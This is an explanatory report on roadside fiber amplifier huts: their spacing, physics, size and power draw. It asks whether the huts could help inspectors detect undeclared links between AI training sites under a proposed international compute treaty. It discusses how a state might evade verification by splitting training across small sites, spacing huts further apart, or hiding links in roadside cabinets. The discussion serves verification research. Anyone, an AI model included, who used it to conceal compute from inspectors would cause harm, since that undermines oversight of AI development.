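# Amplifier huts as evidence of long-haul fiber links between AI computing sites

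## What is an amplifier hut, and why would an AI agreement care about one?

An amplifier hut is a small powered building, normally unstaffed, beside a long-distance fiber-optic cable. It houses in-line amplifiers (ILAs), which boost the light in the fiber partway along its route. Light fades as it travels through glass, so a long route on land needs such a site roughly every 80 to 100 km, according to Meta, which is redesigning these buildings. Telecom companies have built roadside sites of this kind since the late 1970s. The huts may now matter to AI governance, though indirectly, because developers train single models across several data centers connected by fiber. An agreement that limits the computing at each site therefore has to account for the links between sites.

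### From one data center to another

Light Source Communications' *LSC Supports AI Innovation With New Dark Fiber Route* describes a 500-mile (800 km) line under construction in the central United States, from St. Louis to Tulsa, with eight in-line amplifier sites. The line will connect to data centers in both cities, and its anchor customer is a "hyperscale" tenant (one of the very large cloud or internet companies). The builder expects to finish it in the third quarter of 2027.

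A signal from St. Louis starts at a terminal site, the building at either end of a link where signals enter and leave the fiber. A laser there turns the electrical signal from the data center's network into light of one exact wavelength, or colour. Each wavelength carries its own data channel, and an optical filter combines dozens of them onto a single fiber. The cable then runs underground, commonly along a road, railway or pipeline. Eight huts divide 500 miles into nine spans, the stretches of fiber between neighbouring powered sites, so each span averages about 90 km.

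Inside the hut, the fiber passes through an amplifier, typically a length of special fiber containing the element erbium. A second laser pumps energy into the erbium, which transfers it to all wavelengths of the passing signal at once. Juniper Networks' *Optical Inline Amplifier Description* documents a unit of this type that handles traffic in both directions. CESNET's *SDN Inline Amplifier*, a product page from the Czech academic network, describes one that takes up a single rack slot, about 4.5 cm high, and compensates for a loss of up to 25 decibels, at which only about one part in 300 of the original light arrives. This unit has a management channel on an extra wavelength in the fiber, so its operator can supervise it remotely without a separate data line, but it still needs electricity on site.

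The light leaves the hut at full strength and fades over the next span. Each hut along the route repeats the process, and the terminal site in Tulsa then separates the wavelengths and converts them back into electrical signals. Because the huts work in series, a failure at one site takes down the whole intercity route, as Meta points out, and a site with no room to grow keeps the whole route at its present capacity.

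Optical amplifiers boost light without converting it to an electrical signal, as Thunder-Link's *Ultra-Long-Haul Transmission* explains, so they boost any noise along with the data. A regenerator converts the light to an electrical signal, cleans it and sends it out again. Routes need regeneration far less often than amplification. People loosely call both devices repeaters. Data Center Dynamics' *Meta looks to redesign ILA fiber repeater buildings for modern networks* compares the huts on land with the repeaters that sit about every 100 km along a submarine cable.

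Some links between data centers have no hut. A short link is a single span, with powered equipment only at its terminal sites. Two buildings on opposite sides of a city are usually connected this way. A long link has two or more spans and needs at least one powered site along the way.

A company may lease dark fiber, which is installed fiber without transmission equipment, and use its own lasers and amplifiers to send data over it. It then commonly rents rack space in the huts as well. Alternatively, it may lease a wavelength from a carrier, which runs all the equipment and carries other customers' traffic through the same fiber and amplifiers. The St. Louis–Tulsa line is a dark fiber route.

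### Why limits on computing lead to the cable

Proposals for international limits on AI often regulate computing, because frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialized chips, which are easier to count than ideas. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a full draft treaty of this type. It was written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants to halt the development of superhuman AI. The draft would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> floating-point operations (the elementary calculations that make up a run) and put runs above 10<sup>22</sup> under supervision.

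To enforce such a ceiling, inspectors have to find the chips. Chips are commonly counted in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia data-center chip. Scher and colleagues think sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide because of their size and power draw, and that intelligence services could probably find sites of around 10,000. They consider it unclear whether sites of 1,000 could be found, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100.

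An evader therefore has a reason to split the work. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) compared one site of 100,000 H100s with twenty data centers of 5,000 each. They judged that a state which already had the chips could likely conceal a site of 5,000, which would draw about 6 MW, as much as some 5,500 American homes. Even if splitting the work made the training run 30 percent more expensive, a government set on breaking an agreement could easily pay that. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls dividing a run among providers to keep each part below a reporting threshold "compute structuring", by analogy with money launderers breaking up large sums.

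Twenty sites can carry out one training run together only if they keep exchanging results. Usually, each site holds a copy of the model and uses its own batch of data to compute a gradient, a list of the adjustments that would reduce the model's errors. The sites then pool their gradients, apply the same update to every copy and move on to the next batch. *Distributed Training using an Intelligent Network* (2026) identifies the pooling step as the bottleneck, because in a naive version the machines would spend far too much time waiting for one another. The sites can send their gradients to a central server or exchange them directly. According to *ScaleAcross* (2026), direct exchange suffers badly from irregular delays over long distances and needs a link with consistently high capacity. In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) found that sites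 that only answer users' requests have no comparable need, because the copies of a model that serve users do not have to communicate with each other.

At least one large developer already routinely trains models across sites. In a passage quoted by Scher and Thiergart, Google reported that it trained its Gemini Ultra model in multiple data centers over its own network, which was fast enough for the sites to update in step. This approach depends on high-capacity fiber between known places, so huts could be evidence of it. *Distributed Training using an Intelligent Network* cites a second example, INTELLECT-1, a ten-billion-parameter model trained across three continents. INTELLECT-1 was a far smaller model, but it suggests that some training can use much lower-capacity connections, and a run that can use an ordinary internet connection does not need a dedicated route that huts might reveal.

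A verifier therefore needs more than a count of the chips in each building. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) breaks verification into several goals, one of which is to establish that nobody has hidden AI data centers or large, decentralized collections of chips. *The Closing Window* (2026) reviews what a government might do about distributed training: cap the memory of unmonitored clusters, lower their permitted size, ask internet providers to look for suspicious transfers, or assign that search to intelligence agencies. It acknowledges that a competent adversary might disguise the transfers. Amplifier huts would be evidence of the physical route rather than the traffic on it.

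### How one draft defines a cluster

The draft treaty from MIRI deals with linked sites through its definition of a "covered chip cluster", the unit that a country must declare and open to monitoring. A set of chips falls under the definition if it exceeds 16 H100-equivalents and forms a single networked cluster. Scher and colleagues give three alternative tests for the second condition, any one of which is sufficient:

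- the chips are physically co-located;
- the total bandwidth between separate machines is more than 25 gigabits per second;
- the chips are "networked to perform workloads together".

Both numbers are compromises. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so hardly any private individual would exceed the threshold by accident. Running at full capacity, under optimistic assumptions, these chips would reach the supervised level of 10<sup>22</sup> operations in about a week but would need two years to reach the prohibited level. The bandwidth figure is higher than internet connections outside data centers normally provide and lower than AI hardware uses internally.

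The third test already prohibited secret distributed training, but violations were hard to prove, so in April 2026 the institute changed the definition of a covered cluster. MIRI Technical Governance Team's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes an evader who gathers thousands of chips in small groups, each below the threshold. If inspectors find one group, the evader denies that it belongs to anything larger. The old definition measured a cluster only by its computing speed. The new one also covers any cluster with more than 1,280 GB of accelerator memory, the amount in 16 H100s. For example, Nvidia's older 80 GB A100 has as much memory as an H100 but about a third of the speed, so around fifty fit under the old limit and only sixteen fit under the new one. In the institute's own simulation, the change nearly doubles the evader's costs and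 requires five times as many separate groups. Those results extrapolate from published experiments to larger scales than anyone has tried, and the full report behind them had not yet been published when the team announced the change.

The definition sets no maximum distance for "co-located", and the closest it comes to explaining the term is an example of three servers in the same building. Whether two groups of chips count as one cluster depends on the capacity or use of the link between them, which a map doesn't show. Groups 800 km apart are one cluster if they work together, and unconnected groups at opposite ends of a town are presumably separate clusters.

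This limits what huts could contribute under the current draft. The evader whom the April change targets would run tens of thousands of tiny sites over the ordinary internet, so no new cable route would reveal them. A site with thousands of chips must be declared whether or not it is linked to another. Between these cases, huts could help check what countries declare. The draft requires each party to submit a register of its clusters, updated at least every 90 days, that lists the location of the chips and their "associated interconnects", a phrase it doesn't define. If the phrase includes fiber between sites, other parties would want a way to discover links missing from the register without relying on the host's word. Such evidence would be more useful under an agreement that set the ceiling per site at thousands of chips instead of sixteen, because the links would determine whether several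 lawful sites together formed an unlawful one.

### The hypothesis

The cable is buried, so satellites and passers-by can't see it, and a short link offers little else to look for. But a long cable must surface at powered sites. Each should have a building, an electricity supply and siting records, meaning the zoning files, land grants and other documents created when someone places, powers or sells a hut. If so, long links between AI sites are easier to detect than short ones. A minimum-distance rule, under which large AI sites would have to stand a set distance apart or count as one site, would then make any undeclared link between sites long enough to be easier to detect.

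Whether the hypothesis holds depends partly on whether the sites must exist. That depends on how far light can travel through fiber before it needs amplifying, and on whether a determined builder could put the amplifiers somewhere other than a roadside hut, such as in a building that already has power for another purpose.

A hut is evidence of a long cable, but most long cables have nothing to do with AI training. By Meta's count, American operators had installed 159,779 miles of intercity fiber by 1998. At one site every 50 to 60 miles, that implies roughly 3,000 huts. EXA Infrastructure's *Behind the Scenes of Europe’s Digital Infrastructure* (2025) reports that a single operator runs hundreds in Europe. A hut may also serve several customers. Fiber Broadband Association's *Fiber for Breakfast Week 7 The Unsung Connectors of Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) mentions rural internet providers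 and small local data centers as possible users. Anyone who drives from St. Louis to Tulsa after 2027 should be able to find some of the eight sites, but we know that a hyperscale company is the main tenant only because Light Source Communications announced it.

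## How far can a fiber link run before it needs a powered site?

With standard equipment, a link can cover about 120 km of fiber without a powered site along the way if both terminal sites have amplifiers. Longer links need huts. Without amplifiers, the limit is between 10 and 80 km, depending on the transceivers (the units that contain the laser and the receiver). These limits exist because the glass weakens the light and the amplifiers that make up for the loss add noise.

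### How much light a span loses

Engineers express attenuation, the loss of light in a fiber, in decibels (dB), a logarithmic scale:

loss (dB) = 10 × log<sub>10</sub>(power entering ÷ power leaving)

A loss of 3 dB halves the light, 10 dB leaves a tenth and 20 dB leaves a hundredth. Losses in decibels add up along a route, so the fiber loss over a span is the loss per kilometre multiplied by the length. Doran and Ellis (2014) treat 0.2 dB per km as a routine value in *Minimising total energy requirements in amplified links by optimising amplifier spacing*. At that rate, 100 km of fiber loses 20 dB, and 1 percent of the light arrives. A span of 60 km delivers about 6 percent, 80 km delivers 2.5 percent and 120 km delivers 0.4 percent.

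Real spans lose somewhat more. Crews lay cable in sections of a few kilometres and fuse the fibers end to end, and each of these splices loses a little light, as does each connector inside a building. If these joints raise the average loss to 0.25 dB per km, the same 100 km loses 25 dB and only 0.3 percent of the light arrives. CESNET's in-line amplifier can compensate for a loss of at most 25 dB.

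A stronger laser can't replace the huts. Over the 800 km from St. Louis to Tulsa, unamplified light would lose 160 dB. A one-milliwatt laser emits nearly 8 × 10<sup>15</sup> photons a second, of which fewer than one, on average, would reach Tulsa. Making the laser a thousand times more powerful would add 30 dB, enough to offset the loss over only 150 km of fiber.

### Why each amplifier adds noise

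In an erbium amplifier, a pump laser keeps erbium atoms in an excited state. When a signal photon passes an excited atom, the atom releases a matching photon. Some atoms, however, release photons at random. The amplifier boosts these stray photons too, producing a faint background glow called amplified spontaneous emission. The glow covers the same wavelengths as the signal, so a filter can't separate the two.

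The usual measure of the damage is the optical signal-to-noise ratio (OSNR), which compares the power of one channel with the power of the noise in a narrow slice of the spectrum, by convention 12.5 GHz wide. For a chain of equal spans, engineers estimate it as follows:

OSNR (dB) = 58 + channel power (dBm) − span loss (dB) − noise figure (dB) − 10 log<sub>10</sub>(number of spans)

The channel power is the power of one wavelength as it enters each span, measured in dBm, or decibels relative to one milliwatt. Keysight's *Making OSNR Measurements in a Modulated DWDM Signal Environment*, a guide from a maker of test equipment, gives the single-span version, which shows where the 58 comes from. Even an excellent amplifier adds some noise, and the natural unit for that noise is Planck's constant times the light's frequency times the width of the slice. For the infrared light in these systems,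 that product is about 1.6 billionths of a watt, or −58 dBm. An amplifier's noise figure is the number of decibels by which its noise, measured as if it entered at the input, exceeds that level.

Take ten spans of 100 km, a channel power of 0 dBm and a noise figure of 5 dB. After the first span the signal reaches the amplifier at −20 dBm. The amplifier's noise, on the same footing, is −58 + 5 = −53 dBm. The signal is therefore 33 dB above the noise, or about 2,000 times as strong. Each later amplifier restores the signal to its original level and adds the same amount of noise again. After ten spans there is ten times as much noise, which costs another 10 dB:

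58 + 0 − 20 − 5 − 10 = 23 dB

At the far end, the signal is 200 times as strong as the noise. The ten spans need ten amplifiers, nine in huts and one in the receiving terminal site.

The distance between huts affects the quality of a link much more than the link's total length does. In the estimate, doubling the number of spans lowers the OSNR by 3 dB, and so does making every span just 15 km longer. A 2,000 km route with 80 km spans has the same OSNR, 23 dB, as a 1,000 km route with 100 km spans.

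The estimate also suggests launching more power into each span, which helps up to a point. Intense light slightly changes the optical properties of the glass, so the channels distort themselves and one another. In the model that Doran and Ellis use, this distortion acts as extra noise that grows with the cube of the power, so doubling the power doubles the signal but multiplies the distortion by eight. The best power is the one at which the distortion is half as strong as the amplifier noise. At that power, the true signal-to-noise ratio is a little under 2 dB worse than the simple estimate.

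### What a receiver needs

The most useful benchmark for links between data centers comes from OIF (the Optical Internetworking Forum), an industry body of more than 150 companies that writes specifications so that different makers' transceivers work together. OIF's *Implementation Agreement for 800ZR Coherent Interfaces* (2024) covers modules that send 800 gigabits per second on one wavelength. The transmitter sets the light in each of two polarizations to one of 16 combinations of strength and phase, about 118 billion times a second. Noise makes neighbouring combinations harder to tell apart, causing errors at the receiver.

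Error correction repairs most of the wrong bits, as long as there are not too many. OIF's "OSNR tolerance" is the lowest OSNR at which the corrected data contain at most one wrong bit in 10<sup>15</sup>, or about one every twenty minutes at this speed. An 800ZR receiver must achieve this at 27 dB, where the signal is 500 times as strong as the noise. For 400ZR, the older 400-gigabit version, OIF sets the limit at 26 dB.

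The ten-span example, at 23 dB, falls short of both limits. By the same estimate, an 800ZR signal would stay within its limit for three spans of 100 km and just miss it after a fourth. A signal would just meet the 400ZR limit after five spans. Both results are optimistic, because OIF measures the tolerance with the two modules connected by a short piece of fiber. A real route adds penalties, such as up to 1.8 dB when light loses more power in one polarization than in the other.

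Chromatic dispersion, like noise, limits how far these modules can send a signal. Different wavelengths travel through glass at slightly different speeds, so each symbol spreads into its neighbours. OIF requires an 800ZR receiver to correct 2,400 picoseconds of spread per nanometre of wavelength. If each kilometre of fiber adds 20 picoseconds per nanometre, as Doran and Ellis assume in their example, the spread reaches that limit after 120 km. Amplifiers don't reverse the spread, so a link with a chain of huts generally needs transceivers designed for longer routes.

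### How far short links reach today

The reach of a short link depends heavily on whether its terminal sites contain amplifiers. These amplifiers sit in the same racks and buildings as the transceivers, so they add no sites along the route.

| Equipment | No amplifiers | Amplifiers only at the ends |
|---|---|---|
| 400ZR, OIF specification | less than 55 km | up to 120 km |
| 400ZR, Juniper Networks module | less than 40 km | less than 120 km |
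| 800LR, OIF specification | up to 10 km | outside its scope |
| 800ZR, OIF specification | outside its scope | 80 to 120 km |
| 800ZR, Cisco module | up to 75 km | up to 120 km |

The first figure in the table is a calculation. OIF allows an unamplified 400ZR link to lose 11 dB, minus an allowance for other defects in the link, and 55 km of perfect fiber would lose 11 dB. At Juniper Networks' limit of 40 km, the fiber would lose 8 dB, leaving 3 dB for everything else. 800LR has a 10 km limit because it is meant for cheap, low-power connections within a campus or city.

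Cisco's data sheet, updated in July 2026, gives the longest distances without amplifiers: up to 75 km for the 800ZR module and 80 km for a more capable version, 800G ZR+. The modules transmit at slightly more than 1 dBm. After 75 km of fiber at 0.2 dB per km, a 1 dBm signal would arrive at −14 dBm, but OIF only requires 800ZR receivers to work down to −9 dBm on amplified links. Cisco's distances therefore seem to depend on fiber in good condition and receivers that exceed the specification, and are best read as upper limits.

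Specifications and vendors both put the reach of a link with amplifiers at each end at about 120 km, and the noise estimate shows why. At 0.2 dB per km, a 120 km span loses 24 dB. With 0 dBm of channel power and a noise figure of 5 dB, the OSNR is 29 dB, 2 dB above what an 800ZR receiver needs. Splices could easily use up that margin. At 0.25 dB per km, the span would lose 30 dB, and the operator would have to launch considerably more power or accept a shorter distance. This is presumably why OIF gives the reach as a range, 80 to 120 km.

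Short links can also carry a great deal of data. OIF's 800ZR plan allows 32 wavelengths, which together carry 25.6 terabits per second in each direction over one pair of fibers. That is about a thousand times the 25 gigabits per second at which MIRI's draft treaty would treat separate machines as one cluster. Unamplified 400ZR links carry less because the specification covers a single wavelength, although a company with many fibers in a cable could use one wavelength on each. Two AI sites at opposite ends of a metropolitan region can therefore have a very fast connection without a hut.

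### When a link needs a regenerator

Amplifiers can't remove noise, so a route needs a regenerator once the optical signal-to-noise ratio (OSNR) falls to the receiver's limit. EdgeOptic, a supplier of optical modules, calls the OSNR limit a key factor in how far a wavelength can travel before regeneration.

At current channel rates, that point is usually more than 1,000 km away. Cisco states a reach of over 1,000 km for its 800G ZR+ modules on amplified routes, but warns that the actual reach depends on the fiber and the design of the route. These modules use a more elaborate way of encoding data. In its usual form, it sends weaker combinations of light more often than stronger ones to make better use of the available power. Cisco doesn't publish the OSNR the modules require, so its claim can't be compared directly with the 23 dB of the ten-span example.

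Operators can extend a link without regeneration by running the same modules more slowly, at 600 or 400 gigabits per second. One of the slower settings uses only four combinations of light per polarization, which a receiver can tell apart through much more noise, but the route then needs twice as many wavelengths for the same traffic. Spacing the huts more closely would also help. With these options, operators could link most pairs of AI sites in the same part of a continent without any regenerator. Where a route does need one, it can go into a site that would have held an amplifier anyway, so regenerators add little to the number of sites that someone could look for.

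### Why huts stand 80 to 100 km apart

The first roadside sites were much closer together. GTE, a US telephone company, opened the first fiber-optic network in 1977, and early sites were 30 to 40 km apart, according to Meta. They must have contained regenerators, because optical amplifiers only came into use in the 1990s. Purer fiber and better optical equipment soon increased the spacing to 80 to 100 km, where it has largely remained. Juniper Networks gives the same range for its in-line amplifier. A 1,000 km route that once needed 24 to 33 sites now needs 9 to 12.

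Operators have a financial reason to continue the trend, since every hut needs land, a building and a power supply, but noise is the main limit. On a 1,000 km route with the same assumptions as before, lengthening the spans from 100 to 125 km would eliminate two of the nine huts and lower the OSNR from 23 to 19 dB. Spans of 200 km would eliminate five huts but lower the OSNR to 6 dB. The signal would then be only four times as strong as the noise, compared with 200 times for 100 km spans. These numbers apply to ordinary equipment, and special amplification methods and hollow-core fiber can change them.

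Lower signal quality also reduces capacity. By Shannon's formula, which gives the maximum data rate of a noisy channel, each halving of the signal-to-noise ratio (a 3 dB loss) removes about one bit per symbol in each polarization, as long as the signal is well above the noise. In Doran and Ellis's example of a system with 5 THz of usable spectrum, each such loss would reduce the theoretical maximum by around 10 terabits per second per fiber. A route that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to build earns its money from capacity, so saving a few huts is rarely worth losing that much.

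Energy provides a further argument, and it actually favours shorter spans than operators use. Doran and Ellis asked which spacing minimizes the total optical power of all the amplifiers on a route. Longer spans need fewer amplifiers, but each amplifier has to produce more power. If every amplifier runs at the setting that gives the best signal quality, the power it needs rises roughly with e<sup>αL/3</sup>, where L is the length of a span and α is the attenuation of the fiber in natural units (0.046 per km for a loss of 0.2 dB per km). The number of amplifiers falls with 1/L. The total is therefore proportional to:

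e<sup>αL/3</sup> ÷ L

Total power is smallest when the span length L is 3/α, or about 65 km. The amplifier then has to multiply the light by e<sup>3</sup>, which is about 20 times or 13 dB. The 13 dB figure is the same for every type of fiber, but the distance depends on how much light the fiber loses. Past this point, a longer span makes the signal worse and increases the total power.

In the model, a route with 65 km spans uses 69 percent less optical power than one with 100 km spans and the same capacity, and 46 percent less than one with 80 km spans. Allowing for 1.5 dB of loss at the input and output of each amplifier reduces the best span length slightly, to 59 km. The best length rises to 80 km with fiber that loses only 0.16 dB per km, and to about 90 km with the best fiber available at the time, which loses 0.149 dB per km.

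These results come from a formula, not measurements on a working route, and they cover only optical power. Doran and Ellis acknowledge that every amplifier has a fixed overhead for control and management, from almost nothing to several watts, which slightly increases the best spacing. More amplifiers also cost more to buy. Neither point accounts for the building, which an operator has to heat, cool and maintain however little light the amplifiers produce. With the usual spacing of 80 to 100 km, operators seem to accept somewhat more noise and higher optical power in exchange for fewer buildings. Meta's redesign is consistent with this, since it is meant to make huts cheaper and faster to build and doesn't change the distance between them.

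The industry has had a commercial incentive to eliminate huts for decades, but the number per kilometre has hardly changed since the first big improvement. This helps anyone looking for undeclared links. A builder who tried to hide a route by using fewer huts would face physical limits and higher costs, although secrecy might justify costs that no commercial operator would accept.

### Counting the huts

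The number of huts follows from the length of the fiber and the longest span that the operator allows. If L is the total fiber length and S is the longest span, the route needs L/S spans, rounded up to a whole number. There is one hut between each pair of neighbouring spans, so the number of huts is one less than the number of spans:

N = ⌈L/S⌉ − 1

For example, a 400 km link with spans of up to 80 km needs five spans and four huts. A 1,000 km link needs 13 spans (12.5 rounded up) and twelve huts.

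| Fiber length | Spans up to 60 km | Spans up to 80 km | Spans up to 100 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 km | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 200 km | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 400 km | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| 1,000 km | 16 | 12 | 9 |

The formula gives the smallest number of huts that a chosen spacing permits. Real routes may have more, because each hut needs land that is for sale, a road and an electricity supply, so planners can't always place huts the full distance apart. A hut may also stand where two routes meet, or where a customer along the route needs access to the fiber.

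The table can be misleading for links of around 100 km. It shows one hut at a spacing of 80 km, but transceivers on the market can cover 120 km with none. An operator can stretch a single span further than the spans of a long chain because noise accumulates with each span. Ten spans of 120 km would end with an OSNR of 19 dB, far too low for an 800ZR receiver, while a single span ends with 29 dB. Between 80 and 120 km, whether a link has a hut depends on the condition of the fiber, the capacity the owner wants and, conceivably, how much the owner wants to avoid a hut. Beyond 120 km, standard equipment requires at least one powered site along the way.

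The number of powered sites then grows in proportion to the link's length. This helps a searcher on long routes, since finding any one of the twelve sites on a 1,000 km link is enough to show that some cable passes there. A 150 km link may have only one hut between its ends, so a searcher who misses it has no other powered site to find along the route.

### From fiber length to distance on a map

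All these distances are fiber lengths, and the fiber is always longer than a straight line between the two sites. Builders follow roads, railways and pipelines because one owner can grant permission for a long stretch and repair crews can reach the cable. The route also bends around mountains and lakes, crosses rivers at suitable places and often detours to reach customers in towns. Installers leave spare loops of cable for repairs, and the fibers usually wind inside the cable, so they are slightly longer than the cable.

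The St. Louis–Tulsa fiber route is about 800 km long, and the cities are about 580 km apart in a straight line, so the fiber is about 1.4 times as long as the direct distance. One route can't establish an average, and the builder's figure of 500 miles for its length is a round number. A cable along a straight railway across flat country would have a lower ratio, and one through mountains could have a much higher one.

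If fiber routes are typically 1.4 times as long as the direct distance between sites, a 120 km span connects sites about 85 km apart, and an unamplified link of 80 km connects sites less than 60 km apart. Sites 300 km apart would need around 420 km of fiber and, with spans of up to 80 km, five huts, compared with three for a perfectly straight cable.

The straight-line distance between two sites is the minimum length of a cable between them, so sites more than 120 km apart can't be joined by a single standard span. If the sites are 90 km apart, a fairly direct cable would need no hut, but one as indirect as the St. Louis–Tulsa line would be about 125 km long and would probably need one.

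## What does a hut look like, and how much power does it draw?

A standard new hut in the United States is a one-storey concrete building of about 7 by 11 metres in a fenced yard, with air conditioners on its walls and a generator beside it. With 24 racks of current equipment, it would draw an estimated 120 to 144 kW, about as much as 100 to 120 American homes. The amplifier for a single pair of fibers needs only about 75 W. Commercial huts are large because they serve many fibers and leave room for growth, so the owner of one private link could use far less space and power.

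### The parts of a standard site

Permit files describe recent huts precisely. AECOM's *Special Land Use Permit (SLUP) Application* (2026) seeks approval for Middle Mile Infrastructure to put two huts on a vacant lot beside a shopping centre in DeKalb County, Georgia, near Atlanta. The site would have room for two more. County of San Diego's *Zoning Administrator Hearing Report* (2025) covers a building that the network operator Zayo planned to add to an older site at Campo, near the Mexican border. The two projects use almost the same building, 24 by 36 feet and about 12.5 feet high.

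Manufacturers usually build the concrete shell in a factory and install the racks and wiring there. A heavy truck carries the building to the site, where a crane lowers it onto a concrete slab. The Campo building comes in two halves, which the contractor bolts together and seals. Some operators require protection against bullets.

A chain-link fence normally surrounds the building. At Campo, the fence has barbed wire on top, and a gravel driveway leads in from the road. The Atlanta site would have a driveway 6 m wide, enough for a fire engine, although the only regular visitor would be a technician in a pickup truck about once a month. The cable is not visible. At Campo, it reaches the building through plastic conduits from two buried access boxes.

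The local utility supplies alternating current. Rectifiers convert it to direct current at −48 volts, the traditional supply for telephone exchanges, which powers the racks and keeps a bank of batteries charged. If the utility supply fails, the batteries power the equipment until a generator starts. Most huts have diesel generators, according to *ILAs*, a Q&A from Network Connex, a company that builds huts. The Atlanta site would use natural gas from the mains, so it would need no fuel tank. It would run its generators for about five minutes a month as a test, and otherwise only during power cuts.

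The air conditioners hang on the outside walls and blow cold air into the room without ducts. Each of the Atlanta buildings would have six units running day and night, while San Diego County's report lists two for the Campo building. Denser equipment in Atlanta or larger units at Campo might explain the difference. Four huts together would be loud enough to break DeKalb County's noise rules, so AECOM added a concrete-block wall 2.4 m high around the compound. With the wall, it expects no more than 45 decibels at the nearest houses, about the level of a quiet library.

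Meta traces the basic design of amplifier huts to smaller versions of Bell Telephone's exchanges, and thinks a technician from 1990 would have little trouble finding their way around a hut built today.

### How much ground a hut takes up

A hut can be smaller than the two at Campo and Atlanta. Bonner County's *Hearing Examiner Decision Letter* describes a proposed "fiber optic relay facility" beside an Idaho highway, with less than half the floor area. A single compound may also hold several buildings.

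| Site | Each building | Height | Ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonner County, Idaho | 3.7 × 9.8 m | 2.7 m | 11 × 23 m lease |
| Campo, California | 7.3 × 11 m | 3.8 m | 21 × 15 m fenced addition to an existing site |
| Near Atlanta, Georgia | 7.3 × 11 m, up to four | 3.8 m | 0.5 ha lot, 0.28 ha of it disturbed |
| Typical site, Network Connex | 7.3 × 11 m, often several | not stated | 30 × 30 m compound on 0.4 ha |

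San Diego County approved the first building at the Campo site in 1998 and four more in 2001, and Zayo's project would complete that expansion 24 years later. By then the site already had two standby generators, a battery building and a water tank for the fire service. A new building at an old site may therefore mean only that the operator is lighting more of the fibers in an existing cable, not that anyone has laid a new route.

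Some huts are much larger than anything in the table. The Fiber Broadband Association gives a range of 17 to 200 racks, citing the same Network Connex manager who supplied the company's answers.

### The power of a full hut

The calculation needs the number of racks, the power each rack uses and the share of electricity that goes to cooling and other overheads. Engineers express that share as power usage effectiveness (PUE), the site's total power divided by the power of its equipment:

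site power = racks × power per rack × PUE

Meta gave figures for all three in January 2025. Racks that once used 600 to 800 W now use 2 to 4 kW, and North American huts typically have a PUE of 2.5 to 3.0. This means that for every watt the equipment uses, the site uses another 1.5 to 2 W, mostly for cooling. Meta's data centers averaged a PUE of 1.09 in 2023, and its target for new huts is below 1.5. Meta plans a building with 24 racks, which gives the following totals.

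| Power per rack | Equipment | Site at PUE 2.5–3.0 | Site at PUE 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6–0.8 kW | 14–19 kW | 36–58 kW | 22–29 kW |
| 2 kW | 48 kW | 120–144 kW | 72 kW |
| 4 kW | 96 kW | 240–288 kW | 144 kW |

The middle row is the best single estimate for a modern hut, because Meta tried to design the cooling for 24 racks at 2 kW each. Better cooling would halve the site's power at that load, but then filling the building with 4 kW racks would bring it back to 144 kW.

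The estimate may be somewhat high because it assumes that every rack is full, and many huts have empty space for future customers. It also applies today's PUE to denser racks, although some overheads, such as removing solar heat from the building, don't grow with the equipment. As a rough check, Zayo planned a 150 kW standby generator for its new building in the Campo project. Engineers normally size a generator above the expected load, so Zayo probably expects the building to draw less than 150 kW.

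By the same arithmetic, the smallest hut in the Fiber Broadband Association's range would draw 85 to 102 kW and the largest 1 to 1.2 MW. A site of 5,000 H100s, which Scher and Thiergart thought a state could probably conceal, would draw about 6 MW. The largest huts use as much electricity as a small AI data center, so a power reading alone might not distinguish the two.

Even an ordinary hut could, in principle, power a small AI cluster. A 24-rack building has 48 kW available for equipment, enough for about 40 H100s at the 1.2 kW per chip implied by Scher and Thiergart's figures. The MIRI draft requires a cluster to be declared at 16 H100s. Network Connex hasn't seen AI chips in huts and doesn't expect them, because they would leave less power for amplification. That commercial drawback wouldn't necessarily deter someone trying to avoid declaring a cluster.

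### What the optics need

A single amplifier needs about a thousandth of the power of a full hut. Juniper Networks' data sheet *Optical Inline Amplifier* lists a typical draw of 75 W and a maximum of 115.5 W with 96 wavelengths on the fiber, for a unit that takes up one rack slot. Cisco's NCS 1010, a larger amplifier shelf about 13 cm high, has two 1 kW power supplies. One is a spare, so the shelf should never need more than 1 kW, and it presumably draws well below that in normal use.

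One Juniper unit in each of the eight huts between St. Louis and Tulsa would use 600 W in total. If cooling and other overhead brought total power to three times that (a PUE of 3), the 800 km route would draw 1.8 kW, about as much as a hair dryer. Juniper rates the unit at 19.2 terabits per second, nearly 800 times the bandwidth at which MIRI's draft treaty treats separate machines as one cluster.

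An undeclared link between two AI sites could therefore draw very little power at each stop. It would still need a reliable supply, batteries and some protection from heat and damp, but a roadside cabinet might be enough. The 120 kW estimate is for huts that carriers build to sell capacity to many customers, so a search limited to sites of that size could miss a link built for a single customer.

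Commercial huts are as large as they are because their cables contain many fibers. Network Connex mostly works with cables of 864 fibers, or 432 pairs. Amplifying every pair with a separate Juniper unit would take 32 kW at the typical draw and 50 kW at the maximum, which is close to the 48 kW of equipment in the 24-rack example. The match is partly a coincidence, because operators seldom light all the fibers at once and also install monitoring and other equipment, but it does show that a 24-rack hut is a reasonable size for a busy cable.

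### Huts for AI routes

AI companies now want more fibers on the same route than older huts can serve. Nokia's *When AI meets line systems* reports that AI and cloud companies often connect data centers with dozens or hundreds of fiber pairs and fill the usable spectrum of each one. Nokia sells equipment for such links, so it has an interest in emphasizing the demand. The Fiber Broadband Association says, for example, that builders are designing some of the newest long-haul connections for Stargate, a $500 billion program of AI data centers with work underway in Abilene, Texas.

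Hut space has become a bottleneck on these routes. In Fierce Network's *Ciena makes the case for hyper-rail photonics in data center fiber networks*, a manager at the equipment maker Ciena says a single hut can't hold all the conventional amplifiers that operators need for distributed AI training. Operators can add buildings, as at Campo, or install "multi-rail" amplifiers, which each serve several fiber pairs (a rail is a fiber pair).

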